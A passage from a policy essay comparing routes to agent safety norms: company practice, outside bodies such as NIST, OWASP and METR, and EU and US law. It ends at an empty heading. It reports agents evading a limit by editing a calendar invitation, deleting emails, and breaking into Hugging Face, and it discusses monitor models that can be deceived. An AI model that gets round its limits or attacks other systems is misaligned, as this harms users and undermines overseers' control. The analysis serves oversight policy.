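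A duty to disclose would work only if it also covered what companies record. Anthropic says its data on autonomy exist because it chose to build the systems to collect them. But it cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into a single session, so it knows much more about Claude Code than about agents that other companies build on its models. A regulator would also have to define what counts as an approval. Otherwise, one company could count a click on "don't ask again" as a single approval while another counted every action that followed.

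Access to a seller's data would let other people check the seller's conclusions. Anthropic used its findings to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action. The evidence on fatigue supports that argument, but the argument is also convenient for a company whose customers dislike approval prompts. Much less evidence supports Anthropic's suggested alternative, in which people monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. An independent researcher with the same records could check how often users interrupted an agent before it did something harmful, and how often they noticed only afterwards.

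Anthropic itself has told NIST that no single company's users are representative, and asked it to encourage more companies to publish. Few companies do so yet. For most of the agents in the AI Agent Index, developers had disclosed no internal safety results, even though they had products to learn from. Other sellers can collect the same evidence as a safety-focused company, but they may not publish it unless the law requires them to. That is a better argument for a safety-focused company to sell agents than the claim that only sellers can learn.

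## Can organisations that sell no agents set the norms?

Outsiders can learn enough about agents to give good advice, but it only has an effect if companies follow it. An organisation that sells no agents can't change the default settings of its own product or take customers from rivals. Four bodies have still tried to influence developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with frontier safety policies. OWASP, a nonprofit that relies heavily on volunteers, publishes lists of security risks. NIST issues voluntary guidance. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has managed MCP since December 2025, is less clearly an outsider, because much of its money comes from companies that sell agents.

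### METR's idea and Anthropic's example

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. It wanted each developer to state in advance what safeguards each dangerous ability would require. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, about a week before METR published an explanation of the idea. Anthropic thanked METR for its expertise and credited it with originating the broader framework that inspired the policy.

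Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning they might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably enough to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or would show low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised not to release a level 3 model if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It also said the policy required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind.

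Other companies followed within months. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI had both signed but still had no public policy at the end of 2024.

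METR, which had no product to sell, deserves much of the credit for the idea, but it is less clear who deserves credit for spreading it. Anthropic's policy gave OpenAI a working example and a reason to worry about looking less responsible, which a nonprofit's proposal alone might not have done. But METR had tested early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude, so it could perhaps have found another company to go first. Governments were also pressing for safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit that followed. Anthropic probably made the first policies appear sooner, but similar ones might well have appeared anyway.

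Anthropic did not need to sell agents to have this influence. In 2023 it sold a chatbot and access to its models, and Claude Code was 17 months away.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics had already pointed out that Anthropic could end a pause by revising the policy instead of meeting its conditions. The revision needed approval from Anthropic's board, and METR had no power to block it.

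Anthropic still publishes a policy, which costs little, and the new version adds safety roadmaps and risk reports. But it drops the promise that could have delayed a valuable model. Anthropic's earlier example helped spread these policies, and its revision may make it easier for rivals to weaken theirs.

### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) has published a list of the ten most serious security risks for web applications since 2003. The list is voluntary, but OWASP's advice has influenced contracts and audits. Businesses that want to take card payments agree by contract to follow the payment card industry's security standard, which has referred software developers to OWASP's guidance. Assessors check many of those businesses against the standard. Security scanners also commonly sort the weaknesses they find into OWASP's categories.

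OWASP therefore had a large effect without selling software, but it needed help from organisations such as the card companies, which shops can't ignore as easily as a list of risks.

OWASP published a list of risks for applications built on language models in 2023 and a separate one for agents in December 2025. The agent list includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, agents misusing their tools, and attackers corrupting an agent's memory. Companies and researchers picked it up quickly. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews the responses to NIST's request for information about agents, which closed three months after the agent list came out. Respondents cited both OWASP lists, along with NIST's own publications and an international standard for managing AI. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) is the submission from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that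 works on large-scale risks from AI. It links to a security company's guide to cascading failures, the eighth risk on the agent list.

These citations show that people in the field use OWASP's vocabulary, but not that anyone's agent has become safer. A developer can agree that prompt injection is a serious risk and still release an agent with weak defences. Shared names do help customers ask several suppliers how they deal with the same ten risks, and help auditors compare the answers. If the agent list is adopted in the same way as the web list, it will have its main effect once a large buyer, an insurer or a payment network requires it.

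### What NIST has issued

NIST has published a lot about agents since the start of 2026, nearly all of it voluntary or preparatory:

- On 8 January it published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with a deadline of 9 March.
- On 17 February, in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it promised to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.
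- In May it summarised the responses in a report numbered AI 800-5.
- On 16 October it issued ten practices for handling incidents, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
- On 27 October it set out ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access.

NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says the January questions covered threats specific to agents, ways to measure security, gaps in existing cybersecurity methods, and ways to limit what an agent can reach. NIST asked for concrete examples and case studies, which it needed because it does not run a popular agent.

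Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive responses, including some from model developers, banks, defence contractors, universities and trade associations. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Many also wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a human checkpoint.

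The May report, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents suggested that government offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. The report records what they told NIST and sets no requirements.

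NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) goes further. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order directed federal agencies to call AI by that name. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access a task requires, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and build ways to shut them down quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in security settings "frequently". After an incident, developers should check that containment works before restarting the agent, then inform the affected parties, the government and the public.

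These practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, although the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They give little help to a developer deciding when to show an ordinary user a permission prompt.

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security company's co-founder, argues that they also leave victims exposed. The agencies do advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But victims can't insist on either, because developers are free to ignore the advice.

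The identity principles come closer to the example of asking before a consequential action. NIST published them on its cybersecurity blog in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. NIST concedes that current technology and standards don't fully satisfy every principle. It has yet to publish a practice guide with example systems that developers could copy.

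If developers adopt these principles, NIST may succeed where earlier guidance made little progress. OpenAI suggested identifiers for agents in 2023, and two years later only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had anything similar. NIST is better placed to get rival developers to agree on a shared method because it does not compete with them.

### Did Anthropic get the definition it asked for?

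Anthropic told NIST that the institute's definition of a security incident did not fit agents. The definition depends largely on someone acting "without lawful authority", and all seven of NIST's examples begin with an attacker. As a counterexample, Anthropic described an agent that has no access to email but finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. No attacker is involved, and the user had given the agent access to the calendar.

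In October, NIST and its partners defined a new kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break a rule or limit set by its operator, even an unstated one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary security incident but the source of a control incident. If an agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident.

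The calendar example would probably count if the message mattered, because the agent got round a limit on its communications. The agent that deleted too many emails is a harder case, because it misread an instruction and may not have broken any limit. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incidents and may add a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions, which could cover such cases.

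The new definition resembles what Anthropic wanted, but Anthropic's submission may have made little difference, because many others were seeking similar changes. Microsoft made the same complaint about the old definition, and NIST's January request had already mentioned models that cause harm without any hostile input. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the October practices to a July 2025 White House plan that required NIST to bring AI into its work on incidents. Members of a NIST consortium also commented on the practices.

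### How much should NIST specify?

Anthropic advised NIST to focus on measurement, evaluation and definitions. It argued that the more a safeguard depends on a particular product, the harder it is to standardise. Testers can run the same prompt injection attacks against any model, but whether a permission prompt is useful depends on who is using the product and for what.

However, Anthropic did not rule out NIST working on products. It said NIST would need enough resources to keep up with them and a clear idea of what product standards would add. It also asked NIST to describe what secure defaults look like for developers who build tools for agents, and how a marketplace should vet those tools.

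Anthropic preferred industry-led bodies for setting technical standards. It cited the Agentic AI Foundation as a faster alternative to traditional standards bodies and suggested that NIST's staff join such groups as observers or advisers. It added that this would help keep important standards under American stewardship, a goal that matters less to people whose main concern is safety.

Anthropic's advice would benefit Anthropic by leaving it free to redesign its products and by giving more influence to a foundation on whose board it sits. But the history of auto mode supports the point about speed. If NIST had spent the months between its March deadline and its October practices writing a standard for approving each action, it would have described a design that Claude Code had largely moved away from by October.

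NIST could avoid this problem by specifying results instead of designs. For example, it could limit how often agents delete important data without permission in a standard test. A developer could then meet the limit with permission prompts, an automated check or a sandbox. But NIST would first need a reliable test, so Anthropic's advice to start with evaluation makes sense even for people who want stricter rules later.

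Mallah wanted NIST to be much more specific. He proposed that:

- permissions should expire unless the user renews them
- an agent should need human authorisation for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders
- users should be able to stop an agent, cancel its access and review its actions in one place
- developers should have to disclose every component of an agent, including its model, software and tools
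- companies above a certain size or level of capability should have to report incidents
- federal agencies should buy only agents that meet minimum security requirements

He also argued that an AI model should not be the main safeguard against another, because whatever deceives the agent might also deceive its supervisor. He wanted fixed rules outside the model to come first. This conflicts with auto mode's reliance on a second model. But Claude Code can also use a sandbox, a fixed limit of the kind Mallah had in mind, so the disagreement is about which safeguard should be the main one.

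Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took a position between the two in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. They wanted developers to build in clear criteria for when an agent must get approval, arguing that users would mostly not set such rules themselves. They also warned that an agent might take 50 actions and show a person only three, which gives "merely an illusion of oversight". They proposed voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep some records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days, so that investigators could study what went wrong.

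Sellers did not all want the same thing either. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that frontier developers support, told NIST that guidance on how agents should get access to tools had significant gaps, and asked for more guidance on this and better evaluation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, trade groups asked NIST to publish reference implementations, which would help companies that cannot afford to design every safeguard themselves.

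These responses are a partial test of the claim that governments give more weight to leading suppliers. If the claim is true, NIST's publications should resemble Anthropic's submission more than Mallah's. They do on the question of obligation, since they are all voluntary. But NIST planned voluntary guidelines before it received either submission, and it has no general power to impose rules on developers.

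The identity principles match several of Mallah's requests: temporary permissions, records that the agent can't alter, and controls separate from the agent's own decisions. Mallah probably didn't cause this, because many respondents made similar requests, and the principles also drew on more than 600 responses to a separate paper on identity. Still, people who sell no agents got much of the substance they wanted, so selling agents does not seem to have been necessary to be heard.

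Anthropic did have one advantage, because it could give NIST evidence from Claude Code about how people respond to permission prompts, while a think tank could only cite such evidence second-hand. This advantage may matter more when officials are working out the details of a safeguard than when they are deciding which general principles to endorse.

### When voluntary guidance stops being optional

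Companies could still find NIST's guidance hard to ignore. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to copy it into their own requirements. OWASP's guidance gained force in a similar way through the card companies, but NIST starts with more authority.

This also gives companies a reason to influence what NIST writes. Several respondents want agents to have verifiable identities, and some are promoting their own technology for this. If NIST chose one design, every other firm might have to build on it, and the firm behind it would gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic supports letting websites recognise agents, but warns that companies between the agent and the website could use identification to block agents or charge them fees. Developers who identified their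 agents honestly would then be worse off than those who did not.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that one company could capture the process at present, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry. Small developers are more at risk, because a large company can assign staff to a long standards process and pay for the resulting controls, while a company with five engineers may be unable to do either. ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only respondent to raise this directly, warning NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest technology companies.

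### A foundation funded by its members

The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. The new body took over three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, which rivals such as OpenAI and Google had already adopted. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed an open-source agent called goose. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files containing instructions for coding agents working on a particular project.

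According to The Stack, Block approached the Linux Foundation after making goose open source in January 2025. It wanted a home for the project that no single company controlled, and Anthropic wanted the same for MCP. The two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two, and OpenAI soon joined them.

At the launch, the Agentic AI Foundation had 49 members in three tiers:

| Tier | Members at launch | Fee | Influence |
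|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | A seat each on the governing board, with votes on policy and a say in the budget and new projects |
| Gold | 18 | $200,000 | Can nominate someone for a shared board seat, and meet platinum members quarterly |
| Silver | 23 | Not announced | Not announced |

If every member paid the fee for its tier, the gold members contributed $3.6 million in total and the platinum members $2.8 million. But each platinum member has its own seat, while the gold members share. At least five of the eight platinum members sell agents or services for building them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

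The Linux Foundation says that no member can control the projects alone. Maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions for each project, and the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks. Anthropic could no longer change MCP on its own to favour Claude.

These rules give less protection against interests that the sellers share. Suppose somebody proposed requiring agents to send proof of the user's consent with every payment request. This would fix a weakness in MCP, because a payment service currently can't tell whether a person agreed. Toolmakers and cautious buyers might welcome it. But the sellers would all have to interrupt their users or redesign their products, so they could all have reason to oppose it, even though none of them controls the foundation alone. The foundation offers an alternative to the influence of any one seller, but sellers can also use it to exercise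 influence together.

Some members have different interests. Bloomberg said it wanted to extend MCP so that regulated financial firms could use it securely, and a bank's compliance department might insist on proof of consent. Outsiders can take part too. The Future of Life Institute belongs to one of the foundation's working groups on governing agents, and Mallah says that many of his proposals had support there and in a similar group at the World Economic Forum. However, all 49 founding members were companies, and a nonprofit can persuade a working group without having a vote on the budget.

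Mallah points out that MCP and similar protocols lack a mature way to verify an agent's identity. A malicious toolmaker can also change how a tool behaves after a user has approved it. The foundation is well placed to fix such problems, because a change to the protocol can reach products from many companies. But its members may put more money into faster or more convenient connections, which benefit them immediately, than into identity checks, which mostly prevent future losses.

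A company does not need a popular agent to join. Anthropic released MCP before Claude Code, Block mainly sells payment services, and Bloomberg mainly sells financial data. A platinum seat costs $350,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model and selling an agent built on it. For a company that only wants a say in how agents connect to tools, buying a seat also causes far less acceleration.

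### What outside bodies have and what they lack

None of the four bodies has everything it needs to set a safety norm for agents.

| Body | Who pays for it | What it can learn about agents in use | Why companies might comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | What developers let it test or tell it | Reputation and their own promises |
| OWASP | Members, sponsors and donors | What its contributors see in their own jobs | Customers or auditors ask them to |
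| NIST | US taxpayers | What companies submit, and what its own tests show | Courts, insurers or government buyers may expect it |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Member companies | What members choose to share | Products that ignore a protocol may not work with others |

All four depend on companies for data about agents in use. Mallah observes that no organisation currently sees the overall pattern of incidents, and that companies have good reasons not to report their own incidents. A public body that received reports from every seller would know things that no single seller does. NIST has enough reach across firms to collect these reports, but so far it can only invite companies to send them.

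Speed varies more than Anthropic's comparison suggests. NIST took about nine months to go from its first questions to the October practices, while most of the industry adopted MCP within about a year of its release. But people adopted MCP because it made their products more useful. Frontier safety policies are a fairer comparison because they restrict what a developer may do, and in eight months they went from one company's policy to promises from 16 companies. The first policies came from companies that could act without waiting for the whole industry to agree. Outside bodies can therefore move quickly if they already have a specific proposal and a company willing to go first.

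Outsiders' clearest advantage is independence. NIST or METR could recommend fewer permission prompts without having a product to sell, unlike Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals may also more readily accept a standard from NIST than one that would help Anthropic's marketing. The Agentic AI Foundation has less independence, but competitors trust it enough to fund it together.

Enforcement is the most serious gap for organisations that sell no agents. METR could not hold Anthropic to its pledge to pause, and NIST cannot make a developer report an incident. OWASP's web guidance gained force because card companies wrote it into rules that businesses had to accept. A safety norm for agents may need similar backing, but it need not come from a company that sells agents. An insurer could refuse to cover losses from agents that make large payments without approval, and a government department could refuse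 to buy such agents.

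## Could law do it instead?

A developer can ignore published advice, a rival's product or a voluntary standard, but a law binds even companies that would otherwise do nothing. It also removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and each expects to lose a tenth of its customers if its agent alone asks for approval before making payments. Both may skip this step, even if both would prefer to include it. If a law requires both agents to ask, customers who dislike interruptions can't avoid them by switching, so neither company loses those customers to the other.

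Law could set safety norms for AI agents only if it covered their design. Most current AI law covers what people use AI for, or how developers manage their most capable models.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them.

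*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk. A system can qualify because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. It can also qualify because its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

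Filing expenses and paying suppliers are not on the list, so the Act doesn't require an agent built only for those jobs to ask for approval before it sends money, however large the sum. An agent that ranks job applicants and emails the rejections is high-risk, because recruitment is on the list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company that creates an agent to sift CVs can take on a developer's full duties, even if it did not develop the underlying technology.

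The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would block several ways around these rules:

- Adding a human approval step would not by itself exempt an agent, because it doesn't change what the agent is for.
- Splitting the work would not help either. If one agent reads the CVs, another scores them and a third writes to the candidates, the European Commission would treat all three as a single system.
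- A seller could not rely on a line in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses. If its marketing presents the agent as suitable for almost anything, the agent's purpose would include those uses.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the last point may set a high bar for general-purpose products. It also means that two agents could have identical payment features, but only the one whose seller also promotes it for hiring would have to meet the oversight rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Classification is also often hard. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

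### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The developer must design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the law requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require anyone to be present.

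The recruitment agent could therefore send rejection emails without asking each time, as long as a recruiter could follow what it was doing, correct its decisions and stop it. A recruiter can still contact a candidate the agent rejected by mistake. But a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so a person can only override it before it is sent.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers must also design for oversight in advance if reacting to an agent's mistakes is not effective enough. On that reading, Article 14 would require a high-risk agent to ask before taking irreversible actions, or to let people set firm limits before it starts, even though the article never mentions permission prompts.

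The word "effectively" also counts against prompts that nobody reads. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, which would be hard to call effective oversight. A developer could use something like auto mode to support the people in charge but not to replace them, because Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons".

The Act does less to ensure that customers use these controls. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers must build in oversight and explain it, but that the companies using the system are not clearly required to carry it out. Those companies must assign competent people with the authority to act, and suspend the system if it puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. But an employer could still buy a recruitment agent with a carefully designed review screen and let its recruiters skip the review.

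None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

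One legal duty already applies to many ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, according to *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent that answers a shop's customers must therefore identify itself as AI, but the rule doesn't require it to ask the shop before promising a refund.

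### Rules for models and their developers

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which many agents use. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta refused, so it has to show some other way that it complies with the Act.

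The Code comes close to regulating agents. Developers must assess the risk of losing control of a model and test models with tools attached, not only with questions. But it leaves most decisions about safeguards to them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code lists ways to identify agents and monitor incidents without requiring any of them, and that it does not discuss emergency stops.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers some autonomous behavior, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But it applies only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion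 in damage, so an agent that sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier falls far below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state's law specifies when an agent must ask its user.

| Rule | What brings an agent within it | What it requires of an agent about to make a payment | When it applies |
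|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk purpose | People must be able to oversee, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Dealing directly with people | It must be clear that they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Use of such a model | Nothing directly; the model's developer manages large-scale risks | Already in force |
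| California's SB 53 | Use of a large developer's frontier model | Nothing directly; the developer publishes a framework and reports incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Use of a large developer's frontier model | Nothing directly; the developer's duties are similar | From January 2027 |

A developer could therefore obey all of these laws and still sell an agent that empties a small firm's bank account without asking.

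### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of these commitments into a detailed scoring system and applied it to each company's public disclosures. In the published version, they scored 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was only 54%.

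Like the AI Agent Index, the study measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. It also doesn't compare them with companies under a binding rule, so it can't show how much better a law would have worked. Still, if the public can confirm only about half of what companies promised, promises are a weak basis for a norm.

People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called pledges a good first step because they are faster and more flexible than legislation and give policymakers a prototype of a possible rule.

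The US government chose this route again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord is one page long and creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

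- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

On 3 December, officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by then.

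Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date, so the Accord is easier to monitor than a general promise to be careful. But the companies don't share an auditor or testing method, so two of them could pass very different tests. The Accord also covers only six companies and is mainly about what models might do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. It doesn't address whether a shopping agent should ask before it buys something.

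Binding rules can also be weak if nobody enforces them. Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and can sell a product without a regulator's approval. Authorities can later impose fines or take a product off the market, but they need experts to find the violations. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom did not work on enforcement. It offered senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while METR offered its technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000. A law the office cannot enforce may work much like a pledge, although a company that breaks it still risks a fine.

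### Did the 2026 incidents speed things up?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models were also involved in safety incidents that year. If lawmakers respond more to events like these than to advice, published guidance may matter mainly because lawmakers can use it after an accident.

The US government's main response was the Accord, which came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Accord asks companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, which is what had just happened. This match is better evidence of a connection than the timing alone. By comparison, in 2023 OpenAI's researchers recommended human approval for high-stakes actions, and three years later no federal law required it.

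However, the incidents did not push the White House towards binding rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that in June, before the attack, the president had ordered a voluntary system for government to examine frontier models before release. As safety concerns and calls for regulation grew, he endorsed what he called "self-policing".

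The EU already had a law it could use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Campaigners want the Commission to run its own evaluations as well and, if necessary, impose fines or ban sales. But the incidents did not bring the high-risk duties forward. Parliament and the Council had approved postponing them in June, so the postponement was not a reaction to the attack, and in late November the Commission was still working towards December 2027.

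Governments therefore responded to events by asking questions and seeking promises faster than legislatures passed laws. That could change in the United States. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Even then, lawmakers might address only the accidents that made the news. A law prompted by agents hacking other companies would probably focus on containing agents during tests, and might not help someone whose agent spends too much.

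### Objections to regulating agents' design

Critics worry that a law will lock in a design before anyone knows whether it is good. A 2025 law requiring approval for every code change, for example, would already be out of date. Article 14 avoids this by describing what people must be able to do, but it still makes assumptions about how agents work. It calls for a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* objects that some actions cannot be undone, so there may be no safe state to return to. If a user stops an agent halfway through paying 200 invoices, the user has to work out which suppliers have been paid.

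Lawmakers could instead regulate outcomes and leave the design to developers. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find the safeguard that works best. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, does something like this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive can make companies disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove.

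The directive has gaps, though. It covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim. A business whose agent paid the wrong supplier would not, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. Liability also applies only after the harm is done, and it deters a company only if it can afford to pay.

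Law is also slow to change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before its main high-risk duties will apply. The Commission does have a faster option, because it reviews the Act's list of high-risk purposes every year and can add to it without a new law. But it can add purposes only within the eight existing areas, so it probably couldn't use this power to cover agents that make ordinary business payments. According to a Council of the EU document on reviewing the list, there was also little experience to learn from at the time, because the high-risk duties had not started and the guidelines were unfinished.

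A third worry is that rules differ from place to place. The EU's law applies to American companies that sell there, and some may find it easiest to build one product for everyone. But a company can easily turn approval prompts on in one country and off in another, and Claude Code already has a different default for some organisations. A European rule on prompts could therefore leave users elsewhere with the old default. A rule that changed how developers train the underlying model would be more likely to affect them too.

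Large suppliers can also shape the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues report that members of the European committee writing the AI Act's technical standards come largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. More than a thousand people and organisations contributed to the Code of Practice under independent chairs, but critics complained that leading American developers had privileged access near the end. Leaving the matter to companies would not solve this serious problem, because outsiders have no formal role when Anthropic changes a default in Claude Code.

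Mandatory disclosure of approval rates and serious accidents would avoid some of these problems. Developers could keep changing their designs, and regulators would not have to decide in advance which one was best. Disclosure would also fill the gaps in safety information that the AI Agent Index found. It would help buyers, insurers and courts recognise a dangerous agent, though it would not by itself stop anyone from selling one.

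### What law has borrowed from companies

Frontier safety policies, which Anthropic was the first to publish, are the clearest case of law borrowing from company practice. The EU's Code now calls for developers of the most capable models to have a framework that sets out how they will assess and reduce risks, with tiers linked to the models' capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework too. The Code also calls for a report on each model's tests and safeguards, much like the system cards that developers were already publishing.

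Lawmakers could borrow all of this from published documents, without seeing anyone's agent in use. Developing frontier models may have helped Anthropic persuade governments that its policy was practical. That supports the case for being a serious developer, but not the case for selling agents.

Other rules came mostly from outside AI companies. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included human oversight and a stop button, years before Claude Code existed. The Code of Practice also requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces this requirement to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

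To write a detailed rule about permission prompts, lawmakers would need to know how quickly people tire of prompts, which actions they most want to control, and how often an automated check fails. Much of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, so lawmakers would be relying on data from a product, although a disclosure law could require any company that sells agents to report the same figures.

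## How much does each route speed up AI development?

Selling agents can speed up AI development in four ways: revenue that pays for computing power, pressure on rivals, faster work by AI developers who use the agents, and shared protocols that make agents easier to connect to other software. Much of the evidence comes from the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Companies write such filings to attract investors, but can be penalised for misleading them.

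### Revenue that pays for computing power

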